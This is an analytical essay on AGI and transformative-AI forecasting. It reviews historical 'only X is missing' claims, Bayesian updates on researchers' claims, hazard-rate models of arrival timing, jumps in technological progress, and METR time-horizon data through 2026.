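I. J. Good thought the hard part was building a very small brain. In 1962 he argued that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Newton for a small percentage more. He guessed a date of 1978 for the whole development and a cost between $50 million and $5 billion. He was claiming that only scale would be missing once the lizard-level machine existed, but nobody had built one. Moravec's projection of computing power had the same weakness a generation later.

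Japan's Fifth Generation project also began with a method its planners had already chosen. The project's statement, *Aim of the Project*, makes logical inference over knowledge bases the core of future computing. The engineers' task was to build parallel hardware and software that could do this fast. The government spent ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Uchida and Fuchi (1992), in the *Preface* to the project's final evaluation, describe many difficult technical problems. The project produced prototypes, but the computer industry did not adopt its approach. Watkins draws on a June 1992 *New York Times* report whose headline called the project Japan's "Lost Generation", and he records the training of a large number of engineers as its main benefit.

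The Fifth Generation project is evidence that a government and its best engineers can be confident in a method for ten years and be wrong. It would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast of AGI, though. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. He found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

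Cyc is the cleanest test of an "only X is missing" claim. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program that rediscovered mathematical concepts such as the prime numbers but then stopped producing interesting results. He concluded that it lacked knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC*, the project's founding paper, that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up because they lacked "a substantial base of real world knowledge". They planned to write that knowledge down by hand over the coming decade, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Once a program had a large store of knowledge, it would be able to learn more by analogy.

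Lenat (1995) later estimated that Cyc would need a million handwritten axioms to "prime the pump", and that automatic learning would take over in the mid-1990s. Staff were still writing axioms after that date. Liu, in what he calls an obituary for the project, counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years. Cyc ended up with thirty times the planned amount of the missing knowledge but never showed general intelligence.

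Lenat was right that AI systems lacked broad everyday knowledge, but wrong about how to supply it. Language models have this knowledge, and it is a large part of why they are useful. They acquired it through neural network training on text, an approach he had rejected. His own method did not set off the learning he expected.

### OpenAI in January 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". He had announced once before, perhaps as a joke, that the company had achieved AGI internally, but he retracted that claim within hours. The 2025 claim was serious, and he had better evidence for it than Simon had for his in 1957.

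A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that o3, one of its reasoning models, solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which earlier models had scored close to zero. The reinforcement learning behind such models was also cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced much of the method in the same month as Altman's claim, probably spending about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning stage, so a large company could afford to spend a thousand times more. Altman's claim therefore belongs under two headings, because OpenAI had a method and a lot of room to scale it.

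What has followed supports him more than anything that followed 1957 supported Simon. Models that reason at length have since proved famous theorems and taken over much of the work of programming. But his sentence contains no list of the parts and no test by which anyone could say that OpenAI had finished. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" twenty months later, people could still dispute whether the company had built what Altman said it knew how to build. (How well company leaders' dated forecasts have done is a separate matter.)

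### Claims that a piece is missing

The critics of the 1960s had a mixed record as well. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it, but the success of machine translation has shown he was wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND, but concluded that its criticisms of the AI of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus tended to write that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant that a computer using the methods of the day could not, and that narrower claim has held up well.

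In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, guessed that efficient pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component has a simple function that anyone can describe. This description fits neural networks fairly well, though today's run on conventional digital chips. Shannon thought such a machine would be very hard for humans to invent, and he gave no date for it.

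Recent critics have usually used a task to illustrate the piece they think is missing. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about what happens to the object.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave a longer list in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had written that language models already had the most important parts of AGI. Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know the route to AGI before reaching it. That is a good objection, but it applies equally to their own guess that AGI was more likely "at least a few paradigm shifts away".

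Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is unusual in predicting that AGI will arrive soon while listing pieces that are still missing. In a January 2025 interview, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency across tasks. He also wanted AI to invent its own scientific conjectures, as Einstein did with relativity, and not only prove other people's. He put AGI three to five years away.

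| Named gap | Who named it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that objects move with a table | LeCun, 2022 | Closed in 2023 |
| Five-digit multiplication | Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Closed, by written reasoning or by running code |
| Following the rules of chess | Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Closed for systems that can check a move with a program |
| Not making things up | Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Open |
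| Driving as well as an average adult | Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Closed in some cities, by specialised systems |
| Reasoning | Hassabis, 2025 | Largely closed in mathematics and programming |
| Hierarchical planning and long-term memory | Hassabis, 2025 | Improved, with no agreed test |
| Inventing scientific conjectures | Hassabis, 2025 | Disputed |

The gaps that closed fastest were the ones with a clear test, perhaps because developers could train on it or because clear tests tend to be easy. In either case, a model may pass a task that a critic offered as proof of a missing piece, and the critic may still be right that the piece is missing. LeCun was wrong about his example, but a correct answer about a table is weak evidence that a model understands physical objects well enough to control a robot.

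In *AGI Progress Report*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng measured progress in years rather than tasks. He called a year of exciting work on language models one year of progress on "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". He did not say what the other 49 or 99 years would involve, which makes the remark hard to refute or use.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The best-known study of such forecasts as a group is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 statements about the future of AI they collected, going back to 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast. They reported the same clustering among experts, non-experts and forecasts that had already failed, which suggested that experts had no special knowledge of the date. They found no support for the popular theory that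 people predict AI will arrive just before their own death.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In its own analysis of the collection, AI Impacts did find that futurists and people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This may reflect knowledge or self-selection, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it.

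The sample is also a problem. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012, and 19 from others. (Muehlhauser's page lists 29 others, but the groups would then add up to 75.) Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled the original list, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Contractors with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. Most of the forecasts from Kruel's interviews also had not come due when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, so the collection provides little evidence of whether those forecasts were right.

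The clustering does appear in some individuals' forecasts. Good's central guesses were 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. People often take this as a sign of bad faith or wishful thinking, because a date about twenty years away is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be embarrassed if it is wrong.

But an honest forecaster could produce the same pattern. Someone who believes in a constant hazard of 3% a year will answer "23 years" whenever asked, without changing their assumptions. The pattern is harder to excuse in someone like Good, who reasoned from the steps still to come. If he expected those steps to take a fixed time, the remaining wait should have shrunk over those eleven years, unless he had learned the steps were harder than he thought.

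### Bridges and livestock

In his 2023 essay on AGI, Benson-Tilsen tried to explain what is wrong with the reasoning behind failed claims that all the pieces are in place. He wrote that many people argue AGI could arrive at any time because researchers have removed certain obstacles that current systems used to face. He replied that a bridge holds weight because somebody designed it to, not because nothing is stopping it. Most computer programs do not gain abilities without limit, and the lack of a visible obstacle does not cause them to.

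He had a similar complaint about the argument that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning, or AI that does AI research. People who argue this often mistake a weak example of X for the full thing. In self-play, for example, a program improves by competing against copies of itself. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, and some people inferred that AI now had the process that drove human evolution, which also pitted similar creatures against one another. Benson-Tilsen thinks the evolutionary version had far more structure. Having one useful kind of self-play does not mean we have the most powerful kind, or will have it soon.

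Kokotajlo gave him the most interesting reply, that some processes do succeed once nothing prevents them. For thousands of years, farmers improved their cattle without knowing any genetics, by breeding the animals they liked. If training a neural network is like this, developers can build AGI without knowing how to design it.

Benson-Tilsen accepted the point about cattle but denied that it applies to AI. He argued that breeders select from genes that evolution refined over a very long time, so almost any selection pressure has something to act on. AI developers have no such stock of minds to select from. He said he would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were tinkering with copies of human brains.

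I think this exchange has shifted in Kokotajlo's favour since 2023. Training on human text gives a language model a stock of ready-made material, and reinforcement learning selects from it, which looks a good deal like breeding. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, learned to backtrack and check its own work without anyone programming those tactics. Benson-Tilsen could still answer that text preserves the results of human thought but not the abilities that produced them, so selection will run out of material at some point. He had already said something close to this about language models in his essay. The progress made through selection since then is evidence against an early limit, but not against a later one.

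Another argument for the same conclusion is based on funding. If thousands of well-paid people are trying to build AGI, then either some strong obstacle stops all of them or one of them will succeed. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is a reason to expect progress, but he objects to using it as proof that the necessary ideas already exist. People who use it this way count the researchers' future discoveries as already made, and then conclude that no discoveries are needed. In the Erlang model, the argument supports a high rate of discovery but doesn't show that the number of missing ideas is zero.

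### Right idea, wrong decade

Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* looks at the same problem outside AI. It starts from a 1987 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of what people now do with computers and phones. They were often right about what was possible and what people would want, but this did not tell them when their ideas would work, and typically someone else succeeded with them years later.

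Many ideas were tried years before they became widely used. In 1978 a group at MIT drove cameras around Aspen, Colorado, so that users could travel through its streets on a screen. Google launched Street View in 2007. Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, went bankrupt in 2001, but ordering groceries online is now routine.

In Branwen's account, when a product succeeds depends on bottlenecks, such as the price of some component or the number of people with a fast connection, and these are much harder to foresee than the product itself. An inventor who waits for certainty loses the market to a rival who was lucky with the timing. We should therefore expect many early attempts to fail even when the idea is good, so a string of failures is poor evidence that an idea is bad.

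Chess fits this description. Simon and Newell had most of the idea but lacked decades of improvement in chips. Deep Blue searched through possible moves, as the programs of the 1950s had done, but on vastly more powerful hardware. The Fifth Generation does not fit, because the industry went on to build highly parallel machines but did not run logic programs on them. A claim in 2026 that all the pieces are in place could resemble either case, and the speaker's confidence does not help to tell which, since the people behind both were confident.

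### How much a claim should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. Call a year "near" if transformative AI arrives within the following ten years, and "far" if it does not. When a listener hears a leading researcher say that all the pieces are in place, she should update by

odds of near after the claim = odds before × P(claim | near) / P(claim | far)

The claim that all the pieces are in place matters only to the extent that people make it more often in years close to the arrival of transformative AI than in years far from it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the current year is close, and thinks that somebody prominent would make the claim in 90% of close years.

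| Share of far years in which someone makes the claim | Probability of near after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

If people make the claim almost as often when transformative AI is far off as when it is near, hearing it should hardly change her estimate, and not hearing it should change her estimate more. With the 80% figure, a year in which no leading researcher makes the claim should lower her estimate from 20% to 11%.

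History suggests roughly which row applies. Every year from 1956 to 2015 counts as far, because transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Muehlhauser puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, and says that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect for a long time afterwards. The optimistic years are then 18 of the 60, or 30%, which gives a probability of 43%. Adding the expert-system boom of 1980 to 1987 raises the share to 43% and lowers the probability to 34%. Contrary to the joke, researchers have not always said that AI is twenty years away, so when many of them start saying it again, that is some evidence that it is near.

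Two mistakes would make these claims seem like stronger evidence than they are. The first is to count each speaker separately. If five company leaders make the claim and each multiplies the listener's odds by 1.5, her probability rises from 20% to 65%. But the five have seen the same test results and want money from the same investors, so together they may count for little more than one speaker, who would raise it to 27%. The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the claim it prompted. A listener who has already adjusted her forecast for o3's results should adjust it very little when Altman says that he finds them convincing, unless he knows something that OpenAI has not published.

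The same arithmetic applies to critics' claims that an essential piece is missing. Some well-known researcher has made this claim in practically every year since 1956, and one will surely make it in the year before transformative AI arrives, so hearing it again provides almost no evidence about timing. An argument about why a particular method cannot do a particular thing, such as Dreyfus's, may provide strong evidence, but its strength depends on the reasoning in the argument.

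### A claim worth hearing

People who claim that all the pieces are in place can make the claim easier to check by listing the pieces, giving a test for each, and setting a date. Lenat came closest. He said what was missing, how much of it he needed, and when learning would take off, so we can now tell that he was wrong. Simon and Newell set a date but gave a usable test for only one or two of their predictions. Marcus and Davis gave several tests but no date.

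The speaker must also believe that the list of missing pieces is complete. Someone who names memory as the last missing piece should be willing to say that a system with good memory will be AGI, and should specify a test for AGI separate from the test for memory. Otherwise, researchers could close every gap on the list and learn only that it was incomplete, as happened with chess.

Suppose a company says in 2026 that its system lacks only long-term memory. It promises that by the end of 2027 the system will run a small business for six months with no human help, on terms that outsiders set in advance. A listener might think the system has an 80% chance of passing if transformative AI is less than ten years away and a 10% chance if it is not. The announcement itself would barely change her probability that transformative AI is that close. If she again starts from 20%, a pass would raise that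 probability to 67% and a failure would lower it to about 5%.

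## What each further year without transformative AI should teach

A missed deadline, like the one in the last example, is clear evidence, but most years have no such deadline. When transformative AI doesn't arrive in one of those years, the chance that it arrives in the next can fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how the forecaster thinks it arrives.

### The same quiet year in three models

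Suppose three forecasters all give transformative AI a 12.5% chance of arriving in the coming year. Ann is certain that the chance is 12.5% every year. Ben also thinks the yearly chance is constant but is unsure what it is, so he uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 12.5%. Carla expects AI to become transformative when inputs cross a threshold, which she thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next four orders of magnitude. Inputs grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so they will cover the whole range in eight years.

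After n years without arrival, Ann's chance for the following year is still 1/8, Ben's is 1/(8 + n), and Carla's is 1/(8 − n).

| Years without arrival | Ann (known rate) | Ben (unknown rate) | Carla (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 50% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 6.7% | 100% |

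Ann learns nothing from another year without transformative AI, because she already knows the rate. Ben takes each such year as a sign that the rate is low. Carla thinks each such year makes arrival in the next one more likely. She is like someone searching eight drawers for a key she knows is in one of them, where each empty drawer makes the next more likely to hold the key.

For Carla, how much a year without transformative AI teaches depends on how much inputs grew. The year would teach her nothing if inputs did not grow, and it would count double if they grew by a full order of magnitude.

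Her forecast also assumes that the threshold certainly lies within four orders of magnitude. Suppose she gives that only a 60% chance. Her probability that transformative AI arrives in the coming year starts at 7.5% and rises to 10.7% in the fifth year and 15.8% in the eighth. But her probability that the threshold lies in the range falls from 60% to 43% after four years without transformative AI, and to 16% after seven. Each such year therefore raises her estimate for the next twelve months and lowers her confidence that AI will arrive before the range runs out.

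### Shulman's argument from fast growth

The researcher Carl Shulman applied Carla's reasoning to the real world on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. The compute used for machine learning had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came before 2010 and the rest in the next thirteen years, so growth had been about four times as fast since 2010. If the threshold could lie anywhere in some range, a year that covers four times as much of the range has about four times the chance of reaching the threshold. Shulman concluded that this was a period with "a very elevated chance of AI per year".

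The argument needs lower and upper bounds on the computation required to make AGI. Shulman thinks nobody could do it with the computation in one minute of a fruit fly's life, which is roughly what the first AI researchers had. His upper bound is a brute-force rerun of evolution with some obvious savings, such as not trying the same fatal mutation a billion times. In the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over amounts such as 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. He would also have lowered the probability of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing at the time looked close to it.

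By 2023 he expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance in about ten years. He therefore gave roughly even odds that AI would arrive during the scale-up, if people can build AI at all.

With an even spread, that means a 5% chance in the first year and 9% in the tenth. If compute growth then slowed to its pre-2010 pace, a quarter as fast, the chance in the eleventh year would be 2.5%. So if fast compute growth makes the yearly chance unusually high, that chance should be much lower once growth slows.

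Its weakest part is the even spread, which reflects ignorance rather than evidence about intelligence. The top of the range is also a guess, and a higher top reduces the share of the range that ten years of growth can cover.

### Whether every input is growing

Benson-Tilsen's condition, that every input AGI needs must be growing, affects both the forecast and what we can learn from a year without AGI. Suppose AGI needs Carla's threshold of compute and also three missing ideas, which researchers find at an average rate of one every five years. After five years there is a 62.5% chance that compute is sufficient but only an 8% chance that researchers have all three ideas, so the chance that AGI has arrived is 5%. If it hasn't, the chance that it arrives in the sixth year is 4%, compared with 33% if compute were the only requirement.

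If compute were the only requirement, those five years without AGI would rule out five-eighths of the range. But when ideas are missing too, their absence is enough to explain why AGI hasn't arrived, so the probability that compute is already sufficient falls only from 62.5% to 60.5%.

One response is that research labour is now growing too, because AI does part of the research. If AI doubled the rate of new ideas in this example, the chance of AGI within five years would rise from 5% to 20%. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that the extra labour is real, but Benson-Tilsen would ask whether it includes original thinking.

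Some of the evidence is discouraging. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin describes how Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos with its own researchers. Mythos would have suggested a better direction in 64% of the cases where the researchers thought they had taken a wrong one, but in only 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. The suggestions were also judged by AI. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. That could mean original ideas are scarce, or that the problems have become harder as fast as the team has grown.

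Ord said in an interview with Wiblin that much depends on whether AI progress is mostly hill climbing, a long series of small improvements, or needs rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the idea behind neural networks. Current models may be able to do the hill climbing, but he thinks they have not yet shown that they can produce such ideas. The counter-reply therefore works well against anyone who thinks only compute is growing, but only partly answers Benson-Tilsen.

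### Does the chance fall after 2030?

Like Demski, Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that training compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade, because chips, electricity and the share of the economy that companies can spend on training are all limited. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have found the easy improvements, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters".

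The physical side of this argument is strong. AI companies have been taking a growing share of the chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects them to use a huge fraction of world production by 2030, which would leave little more to divert. He also notes that the supply of AI compute is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. Better chip designs will make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

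*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. A horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The paper tests part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the horizon rises with training compute in about the same way in both. This supports a link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show that researchers would find better algorithms more slowly if their supply of chips grew more slowly.

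Kokotajlo disagreed with Patel about what happens before the slowdown, because he expects automated coding to speed up work on algorithms. In mid-2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as flexibly as a person by the end of 2028. Patel put the same milestone in 2032, two years after he expects his probability to crater, so "craters" may overstate even his own forecast.

A sudden drop in 2030 would also require the forecaster to know when growth will slow. If the slowdown could begin in any year from 2028 to 2033, the expected decline spreads over those years.

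### The hazard rate in a published forecast

Ord's Forethought essay breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by US presidential term. The forecast is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dividing each term's probability by the probability still left when the term begins gives the chance that such AI arrives during that term, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. From this we can calculate an average hazard rate for the term.

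| Period | Probability | Chance if AI has not arrived earlier | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% | 17% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% | 11% |
| Later | 24% | | |

For example, the conditional chance for 2029 to 2033 is 35/72, or 49%. The first period is only about three years long, which exaggerates the rise in the conditional chances, but the yearly hazard also rises and then falls. It falls further after 2037. Kokotajlo left at least a 10% chance of a date after 2050, so the average hazard between 2037 and 2050 is at most about 6% a year.

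A constant rate, known or unknown, cannot produce a rising hazard, so something must be accumulating. The later fall in the hazard could reflect doubt about whether the accumulation will be enough, or an expectation that it will slow.

A simple mixture of beliefs comes close to Kokotajlo's numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI is on Carla's path, with a threshold somewhere in the next eight years of growth, and a 35% chance that something else is missing and AI arrives at a constant hazard of 4% a year. Her probabilities for the same four periods are 28%, 37%, 12% and 23%. If nothing has arrived by January 2033, her confidence in Carla's path will have fallen from 65% to 23%. Kokotajlo did not build his forecast this way, but the example shows how someone can expect AI to arrive rapidly and still expect a long wait if it doesn't.

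Slower growth in inputs would lower the hazard even without such doubts. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasts have a long tail both because of the shape of the distribution and because it expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly in later years. It therefore expected to become more confident if its dates moved earlier or stayed the same, and perhaps less confident if they moved later. By August 2026 the dates had moved slightly earlier, and it reported feeling somewhat more confident.

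Ord's own forecast has the same shape. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and 20% within five, with a median of 2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. The hazard is about 3.5% a year at first, rises to nearly 7% in the 2030s, and averages less than 2% after 2038. Cotra's 2020 report fits too, with hazards of about 0.8% a year in the 2020s, 2.8% from 2030 to 2050 and 1.8% for the rest of the century.

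### Postponing the date

If a forecaster can always move the date, no year will prove the forecast wrong. A reader raised a version of this complaint with the AI Futures Project, asking whether anyone could test its new model before the end of 2031 unless an Automated Coder arrived first.

Forecasters are right to postpone their dates somewhat after each year without transformative AI. Ann's median date is always about five years away, so it moves one year later with each such year. Ben's is seven years away at first and moves two years later each year. Carla's is four years away and moves only half a year later each year. How fast a date slips should therefore match the forecaster's model. Someone who claims to be tracking a threshold like Carla's but whose date slips by a full year every year is in effect forecasting like Ann, unless they can point to other evidence that transformative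 AI is further away.

Some published dates have moved earlier. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later since 2023, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had moved earlier. In 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier and reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions". Not every revision reflects new evidence. Demski admitted in his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that his median was decades away after talking to some colleagues and only a few years away after talking to others.

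Forecasters who publish a full distribution also commit in advance to how their forecast should change if the AI doesn't arrive. If no AI of the kind Kokotajlo describes exists in January 2029, his early-2026 numbers imply a 49% chance that it arrives in the following four years. If he gives 20% instead, he should be able to name some evidence besides its failure to arrive by then. A single date involves no such commitment, and Ord warns that people treat it as the moment when they may start complaining. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave a 73% chance that it would pass without the AI arriving.

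The critics are right that more years without transformative AI would do little to settle which forecast is correct. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 24% chance that it doesn't arrive before January 2037. If it doesn't, the odds in favor of a rival forecast over Kokotajlo's would rise only about fourfold, even if the rival gave that outcome a 100% chance. Arrival before January 2033 would be much stronger evidence in the other direction, because Kokotajlo gives it a 63% chance and Davidson's prior with calendar years gives it about 2%.

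### What should count against each model

Forecasters learn faster from other developments in AI than from the mere fact that AGI hasn't arrived. During the first half of 2026, Wiblin moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier, although AGI did not arrive. His reasons included useful AI agents and fast-growing revenue, neither of which Ben's formula takes into account.

Evidence that progress depends on inputs counts against a constant yearly chance of transformative AI. Because transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, this evidence has to come from smaller advances. If they cluster in years when compute grows quickly, or if abilities rise steadily with inputs, the yearly chance is unlikely to be constant. A long wait could also be enough to reject Ann's version, since she gives 25 years without transformative AI only a 3.5% chance. Ben can adjust to a wait of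 any length, so his model is hard to refute without also looking at progress.

Carla is wrong if inputs grow by four orders of magnitude and transformative AI has not arrived. If she then added a fifth order, she would be postponing her forecast in the way critics object to, unless she had assigned that possibility some probability beforehand. Anyone who forecasts from a threshold should therefore publish the top of their range for the threshold and the probability that it lies higher.

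A threshold model can also fail earlier, if capability stops tracking the chosen input. This has already happened with raw training compute, as Kaplan's figures for Claude show. Kokotajlo proposed a similar check on his own model. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he wanted real data on how much AI already speeds up research, and that the group could change the model's settings if its figures differed too much from the data.

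Forecasts based on coding would become less credible if AI kept improving at programming but not at messier work. Wiblin follows two businesses that Andon Labs has put under AI management, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both were operating in mid-2026, but the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses prove little, but Wiblin would treat a competitive profit as a major sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs. Slow economic effects are weaker evidence against early arrival than they look. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a few human bottlenecks slow everything down, most of the benefit comes only when AI removes the last of them.

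The view that several ideas are missing would be wrong if developers built transformative AI from present methods without new ideas. Its supporters need to say beforehand what would count as a new idea, because otherwise they could credit any success to one afterwards. A long plateau in capability while compute and research labour kept growing would be evidence for the view.

A slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would test several of these views. If capabilities also slowed, that would support Shulman's and Patel's expectation that the yearly chance of transformative AI will fall. If capabilities kept improving at the old pace, either AI labour would have replaced added compute as the main driver of progress, or compute would have mattered less than the threshold models assume. Measuring how much research AI was doing could help distinguish between these explanations.

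## Whether progress has been smooth or sudden

A slowdown around 2030 is still in the future, but other evidence is already available. The records of older technologies show how often progress has jumped above its trend. Forecasters have also made enough dated predictions about AI since early 2025 to score their accuracy.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. The investigation called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible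 continuation would have reached the new point.

Researchers who examined 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed.

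Twelve of the 38, or 32%, contained a large and robust jump. The share among ordinary trends is probably lower, because the researchers chose these trends expecting to find jumps. Several famous advances produced no jump of even ten years. Penicillin produced none in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, produced none in image recognition. Ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018.

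A threshold of ten years is far too high for a field that moves as fast as AI, so this is less reassuring than it looks for anyone who forecasts AI by extending a trend. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 145,000. A company that went overnight from a one-hour horizon to a horizon of a working year would be a little over six years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition.

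The study is more useful for its examples of trends that changed slope. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. A steeper slope makes each later milestone arrive earlier by a growing number of years, whereas a single jump makes them all arrive earlier by the same number.

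### Smooth measures and abrupt effects

Whether a technology advanced suddenly also depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated at length in writing in 2021 whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. Christiano expected AI to change the economy gradually at first. In a 2018 essay, he had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that does a job very well, someone will build one that does it passably, and people will pay for that one too.

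Yudkowsky accepted that some measures improve smoothly, such as how well a language model predicts text, but denied that anyone could work out from such a curve what the next model would be able to do. He noted that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build rockets, whereas AI companies are looking for useful abilities and so should find the weaker versions first.

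Smooth improvement in an AI's accuracy on each step of a task can abruptly turn a useless product into a reliable one. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the AI must get every one right. If it is right 95% of the time on each step, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Christiano could still point out that some customers would buy the intermediate version that succeeds 37% of the time.

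In the formula h = g · f(x)/(1 − F(x)), a smooth measure helps a forecaster estimate g, the speed of progress. Yudkowsky's objection concerns f, the forecaster's beliefs about where the threshold lies, and a smooth curve contains no information about the threshold's location.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. This result doubles the odds in favour of whatever led Yudkowsky to his higher number, which is fairly weak evidence. Christiano had also given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

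### The time-horizon record

METR's time horizon gives the longest record of how AI handles increasingly large pieces of work. The first four horizons in the table come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The last assumes a 40-hour week and comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in *The Information*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
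|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 |

Faisal gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, it would have reached only about 11 hours by September 2026. The doubling therefore sped up, at about the time companies began training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

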